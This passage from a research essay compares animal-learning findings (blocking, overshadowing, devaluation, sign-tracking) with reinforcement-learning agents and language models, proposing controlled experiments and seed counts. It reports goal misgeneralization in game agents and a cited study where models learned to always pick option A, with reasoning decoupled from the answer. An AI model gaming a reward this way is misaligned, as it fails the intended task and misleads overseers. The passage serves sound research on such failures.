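Sanabria and colleagues later found much less persistent pecking than Williams and Williams did. Lesaint and colleagues suggest this may be because the two groups of pigeons contained different proportions of sign-trackers and goal-trackers. They chose their model's settings by hand to match the general pattern of results, so the fit shows only that this explanation is possible. The procedures also differed, since a peck did not turn off the light in the later experiment.

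An ordinary policy-gradient agent has no second system of this kind, because its critic does not choose its actions. If touching a signal cancelled the reward, training would make touching less likely until the agent stopped, but this could take a long time. In the logistic model of a policy, an agent that touches the signal in 99% of episodes needs about eight times as many updates to get down to 50% as one that starts at 90%, because it so rarely tries not touching it. An agent that keeps touching the signal for a while is therefore not necessarily sign-tracking. *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agent Navigation* describes an agent that might behave more like a pigeon, because learned Pavlovian values influence its choice of action so that it can react quickly.

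### An agent at the coin's old place

These findings suggest three explanations for why an agent goes to where the coin used to be. It may have a habit of running to the right, triggered by the sight of a level. The end of the level may have become a valued signal, worth reaching for its own sake, like the lever for a sign-tracking rat. Or the agent may still be pursuing the coin but mistakenly expect it to be at the end.

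| What the researchers change | Habit | Valued signal | Mistaken belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| They move the coin | Goes to the old place | Goes to the old place | Goes to the old place, unless it detects the coin |
| They make the coin worthless | Still goes | Probably still goes | Stops going |
| They show the agent that the old place is empty | Still goes | Still goes | Looks elsewhere |
| They make the coin worthless, then let a new action lead to the old place | Doesn't learn the action | Learns the action | Doesn't learn the action |

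The usual test changes only the coin's position, so all three readings can explain why the agent goes to the end. The mistaken-belief reading seems less plausible when the agent passes a coin in plain view. It could still be right if the network doesn't recognize a coin away from the wall, and this has some support because the critic's value estimates don't respond to visible coins. The permeable-wall test is evidence against the wall being the signal in the valued-signal reading, but the agents might have valued being as far to the right as possible.

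Whether the behaviour is goal misgeneralization depends on which reading is correct. An agent that values the end of the level has learned the wrong goal. One with a mistaken belief has the right goal but needs better information, and one that acts from habit may have no goal. The agents could also behave differently if someone blocked the usual route. One that valued the old place might find another way there, while one with a simple habit of running right would probably get stuck.

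Shah and colleagues' experiment with shield-collecting agents comes closer to a devaluation test, because shields became worthless once the monsters were gone. The agents kept collecting them anyway. *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, an online discussion of this result, lists several goals that might have worked about equally well in training, including collecting both shields and apples, collecting shields only while monsters exist, and collecting exactly five shields before turning to apples. It suggests that agents tend to learn the goal that takes the fewest parameters to encode, which here would be collecting both shields and apples.

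However, the agents' behaviour also fits a habit of moving towards shields, or a failure to learn that shields matter only when there are monsters. A rat in a devaluation test directly experiences the pellets' new value, whereas these agents had to infer that the shields were now useless. The agents that trained in longer episodes and generalized correctly could have learned separate habits for periods with and without monsters, so their success doesn't show that they were pursuing an outcome.

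Brown and Young's maze agents had consistent preferences among coloured shapes in mazes they had never seen. This could be explained by a habit of approaching anything red, but not by a fixed sequence of movements. The tests varied only which objects were present, so they don't show whether the agents would still approach red objects after the reward for them had lost its value.

### The closest tests on AI systems

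A limited search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no devaluation or omission test on a deep reinforcement-learning agent or a language model. The closest experiment is in *EVOKE* (2026), which tests whether agents choose actions based on their current goal or only on the situation. The researchers constructed 812 pairs of goals from 134 games that the agents had not trained on. Both goals in a pair had the same state, history and available actions, but no action made progress towards both. An agent passed only if its top choice for each goal was right for that goal.

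An agent that ignored the goal would solve none of the pairs, because it would choose the same action for both goals in a pair, and random choice would solve 0.3%. The baseline policy solved 19.5%, so it took some account of the goal. More than half of its errors were "habitual", meaning it chose an action that was right for the other goal. Training on data that included alternative goals more than doubled the share of pairs it solved. After the full EVOKE training, agents made habitual errors in 6.4% of decisions, 4.3 percentage points lower than after Positive SFT, a comparison method.

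This shows that an agent can make the kind of error a habit would produce, and that training can reduce it. But the researchers changed the goal they gave the agent, whereas Adams and Dickinson changed the value of the reward. An agent could learn to follow each new instruction and still pursue something that had become worthless. The improved agents had also practised with alternative goals, while the rats adjusted to the pellets' new value without having practised pressing for devalued pellets.

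*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) uses "goal-directedness" differently, to mean how fully a model uses its abilities towards a goal it has been given. Most of the models tested could estimate the height of a block from noisy measurements reasonably well when that was the whole task, but did much worse when it was one part of a larger task. The paper concludes that most models are not fully goal-directed. We can't tell from a model's score on this measure whether it acts from habit, in the psychologists' sense, or would stop if the outcome lost its value.

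One obstacle to a true devaluation test is that most agents don't receive the reward's value as an input. Illness changes how a rat responds to sugar, but changing a coin's reward from 10 to 0 doesn't affect the behavior of a network with frozen weights, even if the network represents the coin as its goal. Researchers would have to train the agent further with worthless coins in a separate setting, then test it in the levels where it first learned to run. This is easier with a language model, because researchers can state in the prompt that an outcome no longer matters. But a model that then stopped pursuing the outcome might simply be following an instruction, so the prompt would have to describe the outcome's new value without directing the model's behavior.

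## Experiments that would test the animal findings in AI systems

Many experiments on AI systems lack a comparison group that a psychologist would have included. Five experiments could supply the missing groups. Three of them, on blocking, overshadowing and devaluation, adapt standard animal designs to environments that researchers already use for AI agents. The experiment on accidental reward extends Schulz's *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (2026). The experiment on exposure without reward and the language-model tasks with tagged questions are new proposals.

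Each experiment has a maze version, in which small networks learn from scratch, and a language-model version, in which the cues are pieces of text in the prompt. The maze version is small enough to repeat hundreds of times. The language-model version would show whether a finding also holds for a learner that has already had extensive training.

### Why each training run counts once

Testing an agent on more levels measures that agent more precisely, but estimating what a training procedure tends to produce requires training more agents with different random seeds. Suppose that half of all training runs produce agents that go for crosses in 90% of levels, and the other half produce agents that do so in 10%. A researcher trains five agents and tests each on 1,000 levels. If the 5,000 results were independent, the standard error of their average would be 0.7 percentage points. The actual standard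 error is about 18 points, because the average depends on how many of the five runs happened to favour crosses. The 5,000 results therefore provide about as much information about the training procedure as eight independent results would.

Reinforcement-learning experiments with only five seeds per group can show a statistically significant difference where none exists. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) describes ten runs of one algorithm that differed only in their random seeds. When the researchers split the runs into two groups of five, a t-test found a difference between them (p = 0.0016). Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, give a similar example, in which five seeds per algorithm produced a p-value of 0.031 although the two algorithms performed equally well.

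The number of seeds depends on the size of the effect. Suppose that 50% of control agents prefer a newly added cue and blocking reduces this to 25%. For a test at the 5% level with 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists), each group needs

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ = 0.5, p₂ = 0.25 and p̄ is their average, 0.375. This gives (1.342 + 0.556)² / 0.0625, or about 57.6, so each group needs 58 seeds. Fisher's exact test, which is more cautious, needs about 66. With five seeds per group, it would detect the difference only about 6% of the time.

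This is practical in a small maze. Two groups of 58 runs would take about 77 GPU hours at 40 GPU minutes per run, as in the simplified maze of *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*.

Comparing pairs of agents that share a starting point can reduce the number of runs needed. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends a pilot with about ten seeds to estimate s, the standard deviation of the difference within pairs. Researchers also choose Δ, the smallest difference they would care about, and then need roughly 7.85(s/Δ)² pairs. That is eight pairs if s equals Δ and 71 if s is three times as large. With only five pairs, a two-sided sign-flip test can't give a p-value below 2/2⁵, or 0.0625, even if all five differences have the same sign.

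In experiments on language models, every run may start from the same pre-trained model. Fifty-eight runs from a single model support a conclusion about that model, but not about language models in general. Schulz's first eight pairs all came from one starting checkpoint, so he trained eight more checkpoints, ran three pairs from each, and counted each checkpoint as one observation.

A few runs can also dominate an average. In one condition of the shared-answer experiment by Mao and colleagues, a single run that rose from 13.5% to 80% accounts for about 4.2 points of the 4.5-point average gain. Researchers should therefore report every run and compare both the averages and the share of runs that show an effect.

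### Blocking

Blocking can only be partial in Brown and Young's mazes because no colour or shape appears alone. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' gridworlds avoid this problem because an object can have its own input channel. An agent could first learn that a dish marks the reward, and then find cheese on the dish. A control agent would first learn that a lamp marks the reward, and then also find cheese on the dish.

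Researchers can then train three copies of each agent differently. The table shows the strengths that the Rescorla–Wagner rule predicts if the dish and cheese are equally salient and the agents fully learn the first task.

| Second stage | Object tested | Dish first | Lamp first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dish with cheese, reward of 1 | Cheese | 0 | 0.5 |
| Bell alone, reward of 1 | Bell | 1 | 1 |
| Dish with cheese, reward of 2 | Cheese | 0.5 | 1 |

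The test levels should contain the cheese and a brick that has appeared throughout training without marking the reward. An agent counts as preferring the cheese if it reaches it first in at least 80% of levels, which allows for accidental contact with the brick. A choice between the cheese and the dish would be misleading, because an agent that had learned about the cheese normally might still favour the dish, having trained with it for longer.

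If dish-first agents prefer the cheese as often as lamp-first agents do, that counts against blocking. If dish-first agents are also slower to learn about the bell, they have probably lost plasticity. Doubling the reward tests for unblocking. The animal rule predicts that dish-first agents will then learn about the cheese, but a policy that already succeeds every time may not change. The critic might still show unblocking, so researchers should test it separately from the policy.

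The experiment uses 58 seeds, with two first-stage agents per seed and three copies of each agent, for a total of 464 runs. At 40 minutes per run, this takes about 309 GPU hours.

Researchers testing for blocking in AI systems could take some precautions based on the dispute over failed rat experiments. *Strawman argument characterises critique of Kamin blocking effect* (Seraganian, 2022) attributes the failures partly to the salience and independence of the cues, repeated test trials and reliance on a single control procedure. Repeated tests do not affect a network with frozen weights. Swapping the roles of the objects between runs would control for differences in salience, and researchers could add a control group that skips the first stage.

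Experiments should also vary the amount of first-stage training. In *The effect of the amount of blocking cue training on blocking*, one group of mice had 200 trials with the blocking cue and another had 80. The second group spent the first stage on a different cue, so the groups differed in what they had practised, not simply in how long they had trained. Researchers can use PALMS, Fixman and colleagues' simulator, to calculate in advance what different theories predict for each training schedule. In one blocking simulation, Fixman and colleagues made the added cue more salient and gave the control cue the same salience.

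An agent can serve as its own control in a test of unblocking. In *Vicarious reward unblocks associative learning about novel cues in male rats*, each rat met one new cue that the experimenters expected to be blocked and another that they expected to be unblocked. For a maze agent, some levels could pair the dish with cheese and give a reward of 1, while others pair it with grapes and give a reward of 2. The Rescorla–Wagner rule then predicts an associative strength of 0.67 for the grapes and −0.33 for the cheese. This would be a demanding test because the rule makes an unusual prediction, that the agent will come to avoid the cheese even though it always accompanied reward.

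The language-model version needs a task where only the cue identifies the right action. Suppose the model must look up made-up records in one of two databases, and the question itself doesn't indicate which. The model first learns that the tag "amber" means the north database. It then sees some questions tagged "amber slate" and others tagged "coral jade", all with answers in the north database. Answers to untagged questions are in the south database.

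*Three Ways That Non-associative Knowledge May Affect Associative Learning Processes* describes the same arrangement for people, who learn which foods cause an allergic reaction. "Slate", "coral" and "jade" all accompany the north database equally often, but blocking predicts that "slate" will have the least influence. The measure can follow the one that Yang and colleagues used for needless searches:

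effect of a tag = P(north | question with the tag) − P(north | same question without it)

This version is less informative under GRPO if the model learns the first stage too well, because the model learns nothing about "slate" from groups whose answers are all correct. Researchers should therefore report how many groups contained both right and wrong answers.

Since doubling the reward wouldn't help here, researchers could instead force a wrong choice of database in a tenth of the answers. More than half of the groups of eight answers would then contain a failure, and the tags would still mean the same thing. If the model then learned about "slate", the earlier lack of failures would explain the blocking.

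### Overshadowing

The maze version needs one group that trains with the dish and cheese together, one with the dish alone and one with the cheese alone. All three should collect the same number of rewards, because if they trained for the same number of steps, the group with two cues might learn faster and collect more.

A fourth group should train with the cheese and a brick that appears just as often on unrewarded squares. Agents in the dish-and-cheese group have never seen the cheese by itself, so they might respond weakly to it just because it looks unfamiliar. If the brick group responds equally weakly to the cheese alone, unfamiliarity would explain the result better than overshadowing.

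Researchers should first measure the salience of each cue in separate networks with the same architecture. Suppose the critic needs 10 rewards to reach half its final prediction when trained on the dish alone, and 40 when trained on the cheese alone. The dish is then about four times as salient, so the cheese should end up with about a fifth of the total strength when a network trains on both together.

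A second set of runs could change the dish's salience directly by repeating the dish in several input channels. If each channel acts as a separate cue, the Rescorla–Wagner rule gives the cheese a share of 1/(1 + k) when the dish has k channels, which is 50% with one channel, 33% with two, 20% with four and 14% with six. The cheese's share can be measured as the extra reward the critic predicts for the cheese over the brick, divided by the same difference in agents trained with the cheese alone. The policy's choices between cheese and brick provide a second measure.

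If agents trained with both objects respond to the cheese as strongly as agents trained with the cheese alone, they show no overshadowing. If they respond much more weakly than the rule from animal learning predicts, overshadowing occurs, but the rule underestimates it. Earlier work on deep networks makes this second outcome the more likely one.

In the language-model version, the compound could be a short tag and a long one, such as one made-up word and another repeated eight times. Both would mark questions with answers in the north database. Some copies of the model would train with both tags and others with just one, until each group had produced the same number of rewarded answers. The number of updates that separate copies need to learn each tag alone would measure its salience. The words would be made up because a meaningful tag might suit one database better than the other, giving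 it an advantage from relevance rather than salience.

### Accidental reward

To test whether coincidental rewards create habits, researchers need rewards that don't depend on what the agent does but otherwise resemble normal ones. Psychologists do this with a yoked control, an animal that receives whatever its partner earns. Schulz recounts Russell Church's 1964 objection that the outcomes suit the partner's behaviour better than the yoked animal's, and that testing more pairs doesn't remove this bias. Schulz therefore used two copies of one model, which were identical at the start of the experiment.

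The copies of Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, played a game in which they answered A or B twice. In each pair, one copy usually earned a reward for answering B and then A, while its yoked twin received the same rewards in the same order, whatever it answered. Both started from a model that already tended to answer B and then A. The copies with control gave this answer in 4,039 of 4,096 plays, and their twins in 634. The twins' shift away from it can't be attributed to accidental reward, because starting with B carried a small penalty, and the twins most often answered A twice, which avoided it.

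Schulz mainly wanted to know how the training affected later learning. The copies with control learned a new task faster in all eight pairs. Copies that had done no reward learning were about as slow as the yoked ones, so control seems to have helped more than its absence hurt. In a second experiment, both copies trained on the same prewritten answers, and the copy whose rewards depended on those answers still learned a later task faster in all 16 pairs. Researchers who compare agents after a first stage of training should therefore make sure that both groups' rewards depended equally on their behaviour.

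For the maze version, researchers could train several starting policies that wander around an open room and favour different corners. They would make 60 copies of each policy and reward each copy at the times when another agent, in a different maze, was rewarded. If the two agents started with the same habits in the same maze, they would tend to be in the same places at the same times, so the rewards would not really be independent of the copy's behaviour. Another group would train without reward, to show the effects of the entropy bonus and other parts of the algorithm alone.

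Here is what three accounts predict for copies that start by spending 70% of their visits at one corner.

| Account | Each run | All 60 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental reinforcement | Settles on one corner | About 42 settle on the favourite corner |
| Reward brings out an existing tendency | Settles on one corner | Nearly all settle on the same corner |
| Free reward has no effect | Keeps its original mix | All have a similar mix |

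Under the drift model, between 35 and 49 runs should settle on the favourite corner about 95% of the time. If 57 settled there, something other than drift would be influencing them. If every run kept its original mix, the agents wouldn't be superstitious.

The batch size also needs to vary. In the drift model, the halving time is about 69 updates when each update uses one reward, about 555 when each averages eight rewards, and about 4,400 when each averages 64. Researchers who stop an experiment too early would wrongly conclude that accidental reward has no effect.

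Schulz's game, without the cost, would suit the language-model version because it has four possible answer sequences, and researchers can read the probability of each directly from the model. Schulz's 64 updates of eight plays each would probably be too few to show drift. The experiment should also use several starting models, even if they perform equally well. In a study by Mao and colleagues, two checkpoints both started at 3.5% accuracy, but after the same training with correct rewards, their best runs reached 8.5% and 55%.

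*The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes another kind of yoking, in which a passive agent trains on everything an active agent does. That protocol can't test for superstition, because the rewards still depend on the recorded actions.

### Exposure without reward

Exposure to a maze without reward might slow an agent's later learning about an object in it (latent inhibition), but it might also teach the agent the maze's layout (latent learning). An experiment can separate these effects by varying the object and the layout independently.

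In the first stage, all agents would alternate between levels where reaching a bell earns a reward and levels with no reward. The groups would differ only in the unrewarded levels. In the second stage, cheese would mark the reward.

| Unrewarded levels | Latent learning predicts | Latent inhibition predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Second-stage mazes, with cheese | Short routes at once | Slow learning about cheese |
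| Second-stage mazes, with a lamp | Short routes at once | Normal learning about cheese |
| Other mazes, with cheese | No advantage | Slow learning about cheese |
| Other mazes, with a lamp | No advantage | Normal learning about cheese |

Latent learning is measured by the number of steps the agent takes beyond the shortest route, and latent inhibition by the number of rewards it needs before it prefers cheese to a brick in new mazes. Frequent tests early in the second stage are important, because the agent should start attending to a familiar object again once that object starts to predict something.

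If agents take equally long routes in familiar and unfamiliar mazes, the result counts against latent learning. If they learn about familiar cheese at least as fast as about new cheese, the result counts against latent inhibition. An ordinary policy-gradient agent will probably show neither effect, so the experiment should include agents that also learn to reconstruct what they see.

An agent may also learn slowly because it has learned that cheese means no reward, rather than to ignore cheese. To check this, researchers could train another copy of each agent in mazes where cheese marks a penalty. An agent that ignores cheese should be slow to learn about the penalty too, whereas one that has learned that cheese means no reward should learn quickly.

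*The Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Slater and colleagues, 2023) describes a three-dimensional virtual laboratory where this experiment could be run. It has movable objects, buttons, reward dispensers and a library of thousands of tasks based on animal research. By default, the agent loses a little reward at every step, which would give it a reason to hurry even in an "unrewarded" level. Setting the time limit to zero removes this penalty.

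In the language-model version, three groups of copies of the same model would read different documents before any training with reward. The first group would read documents explaining that the tag "amber" marks records in the north database. The second would read documents that contain the tag but no information about databases, and the third would read documents without the tag. All three groups would then earn rewards for finding tagged records.

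Latent learning predicts that the group that read the explanation will need very few rewards. Latent inhibition predicts that the group that saw the tag without an explanation will learn more slowly than the group that never saw it. Researchers should first ask the models what the tag means, because a model that can't state the rule may never have learned it. If a model can state the rule but still learns no faster than the others, that would be evidence against latent learning.

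### Devaluation and omission

The maze version of the devaluation test starts with training in which each food is always in the same place. Cheese, which gives a reward of 1, is in the top-left corner, and grapes, which give 0.5, are in the bottom-right. The episode ends when the agent reaches either, so agents should learn to go to the top left. Researchers then move the agents to a small room, where half of them find cheese that now gives no reward and the other half find nuts, which are new to them and also give no reward. The researchers then freeze the networks and return the agents to the maze with all the food removed.

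An agent that went to the top left corner for the cheese should now go to the grapes' corner if cheese has lost its value, but not if only the nuts have. An agent that goes to the top left out of habit, or because it values the corner itself, should go there in both cases. The food has to be absent from the test because an agent could have learned in the small room to avoid the sight of cheese, and would then turn away without any expectation about what the corner holds.

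*Predictive representations* (2024) describes a similar experiment on people, with separate phases for learning, revaluation and testing. It also notes that experimenters can devalue food by letting an animal eat its fill instead of making it ill.

Some agents should train briefly and others for much longer. If agents form habits as animals do, devaluation will affect their behavior less after long training. If they ignore devaluation even after brief training, the animal account of how habits form doesn't apply to them. If devaluation affects them more after long training, that would contradict the account more directly.

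An omission test can use agents trained in mazes where the cheese lay on a dish. Researchers would then place the cheese and the dish apart, and remove the cheese whenever the agent touched the dish first. A yoked group would lose the cheese just as often, whatever it did. If the agents are sign-tracking, they should keep touching the dish at a steady rate, even after they have often reached the cheese without touching the dish first. If contact with the dish falls to the level expected by accident, that would count against sign-tracking.

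An agent that nearly always touches the dish rarely discovers that avoiding it earns the cheese. Each agent should therefore train until it has avoided the dish and earned the cheese a fixed number of times, such as 1,000.

*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar, 2026) provides a ready-made confounded training setup for language models. Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar used GRPO to train models on multiple-choice maths questions where option A was always correct. When they then shuffled the answers, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 99% of the time and answered only about 26% of questions correctly, whereas it answered 67% correctly after training on shuffled answers. According to a language-model judge, Qwen2.5-3B reached the correct solution in its reasoning but selected a wrong option on about 66% of questions.

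This looks like a habit, but a model might also have learned to value the letter itself, since choosing A always earned the reward. Some larger Qwen models resisted the shortcut, and each condition had at most three seeds. The experiment would therefore need a pilot study to find a model that reliably learns the shortcut.

To make devaluation possible, option A could always give a blue credit worth a reward of 1, and option B a green credit worth 0.5. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) suggests two ways to devalue an outcome for a language-model agent. Researchers can set the outcome's reward to zero in a separate phase without telling the agent, or tell the agent that the outcome is now worthless. Each method needs its own group, along with a control group for which a red credit loses its value. The test prompts would leave out the names of the credits,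 so that the agent has to rely on what it learned about A and B.

The researchers should also ask the model which option paid blue credits. The same paper notes that patients who did poorly on devaluation tests also knew less about which response earned which outcome. A model that has lost this knowledge might keep choosing A even if it isn't acting from habit.

Researchers could run an omission test on the needless searches in Yang and colleagues' experiment. Once a model had learned to search whenever it saw the web-index line, they would withhold the reward for a correct answer if it searched on a maths question with that line. If the searching is sign-tracking, some of it should persist even after the model has often earned the reward without searching.

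### What would count as a failed prediction

To refute an animal account, researchers need to state in advance how large an effect it predicts and then check whether the data rule out an effect of that size. A non-significant result isn't enough, because a small experiment can easily miss a real effect. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) takes this approach to a different question about cues in prompts. It gives each prediction a numerical threshold and calls the result "unresolved" if the 95% interval includes the threshold. For example, it predicted a relapse of at least 0.25 and estimated one of 0.355, but the result was unresolved because the interval ran from 0.027 to 0.731.

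The blocking experiment could use 58 agents per group and two thresholds, zero and the predicted fall of 25 points. An interval for the fall that lies entirely above zero would support blocking, and one entirely below 25 points would count against an effect of that size.

| Controls that prefer the cheese | Dish-first agents that prefer it | Fall, with 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 14 | 26 points (9 to 43) | Supports blocking |
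| 29 | 22 | 12 points (−6 to 30) | Unresolved |
| 29 | 28 | 2 points (−16 to 20) | Counts against the predicted effect |

A larger experiment might find a fall of 10 points, with an interval from 5 to 15. That result would suggest that blocking occurs but is weaker than predicted.

Some results should not count as evidence either way, such as one in which the control agents never learn about the cheese. The agents must also remain competent. In the colour-and-shape maze, for example, trained agents took about four steps to reach an object, while agents moving at random took 96. Researchers should set these requirements before training, because they could use a requirement added later to dismiss an unwelcome result.

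They should also name the theory behind each prediction, since the Rescorla–Wagner rule and the Pearce–Hall model disagree about latent inhibition, for example.

Running all five experiments in both versions would involve at least ten main tests. If the tests were independent and none of the effects existed, ten tests at the 5% level would have up to a 40% chance of producing at least one false positive. Colas and colleagues recommend dividing the significance level by the number of tests, which gives 0.5% for ten tests. Detecting a fall from 50% to 25% at that level with the same power would require 99 seeds per group instead of 58.
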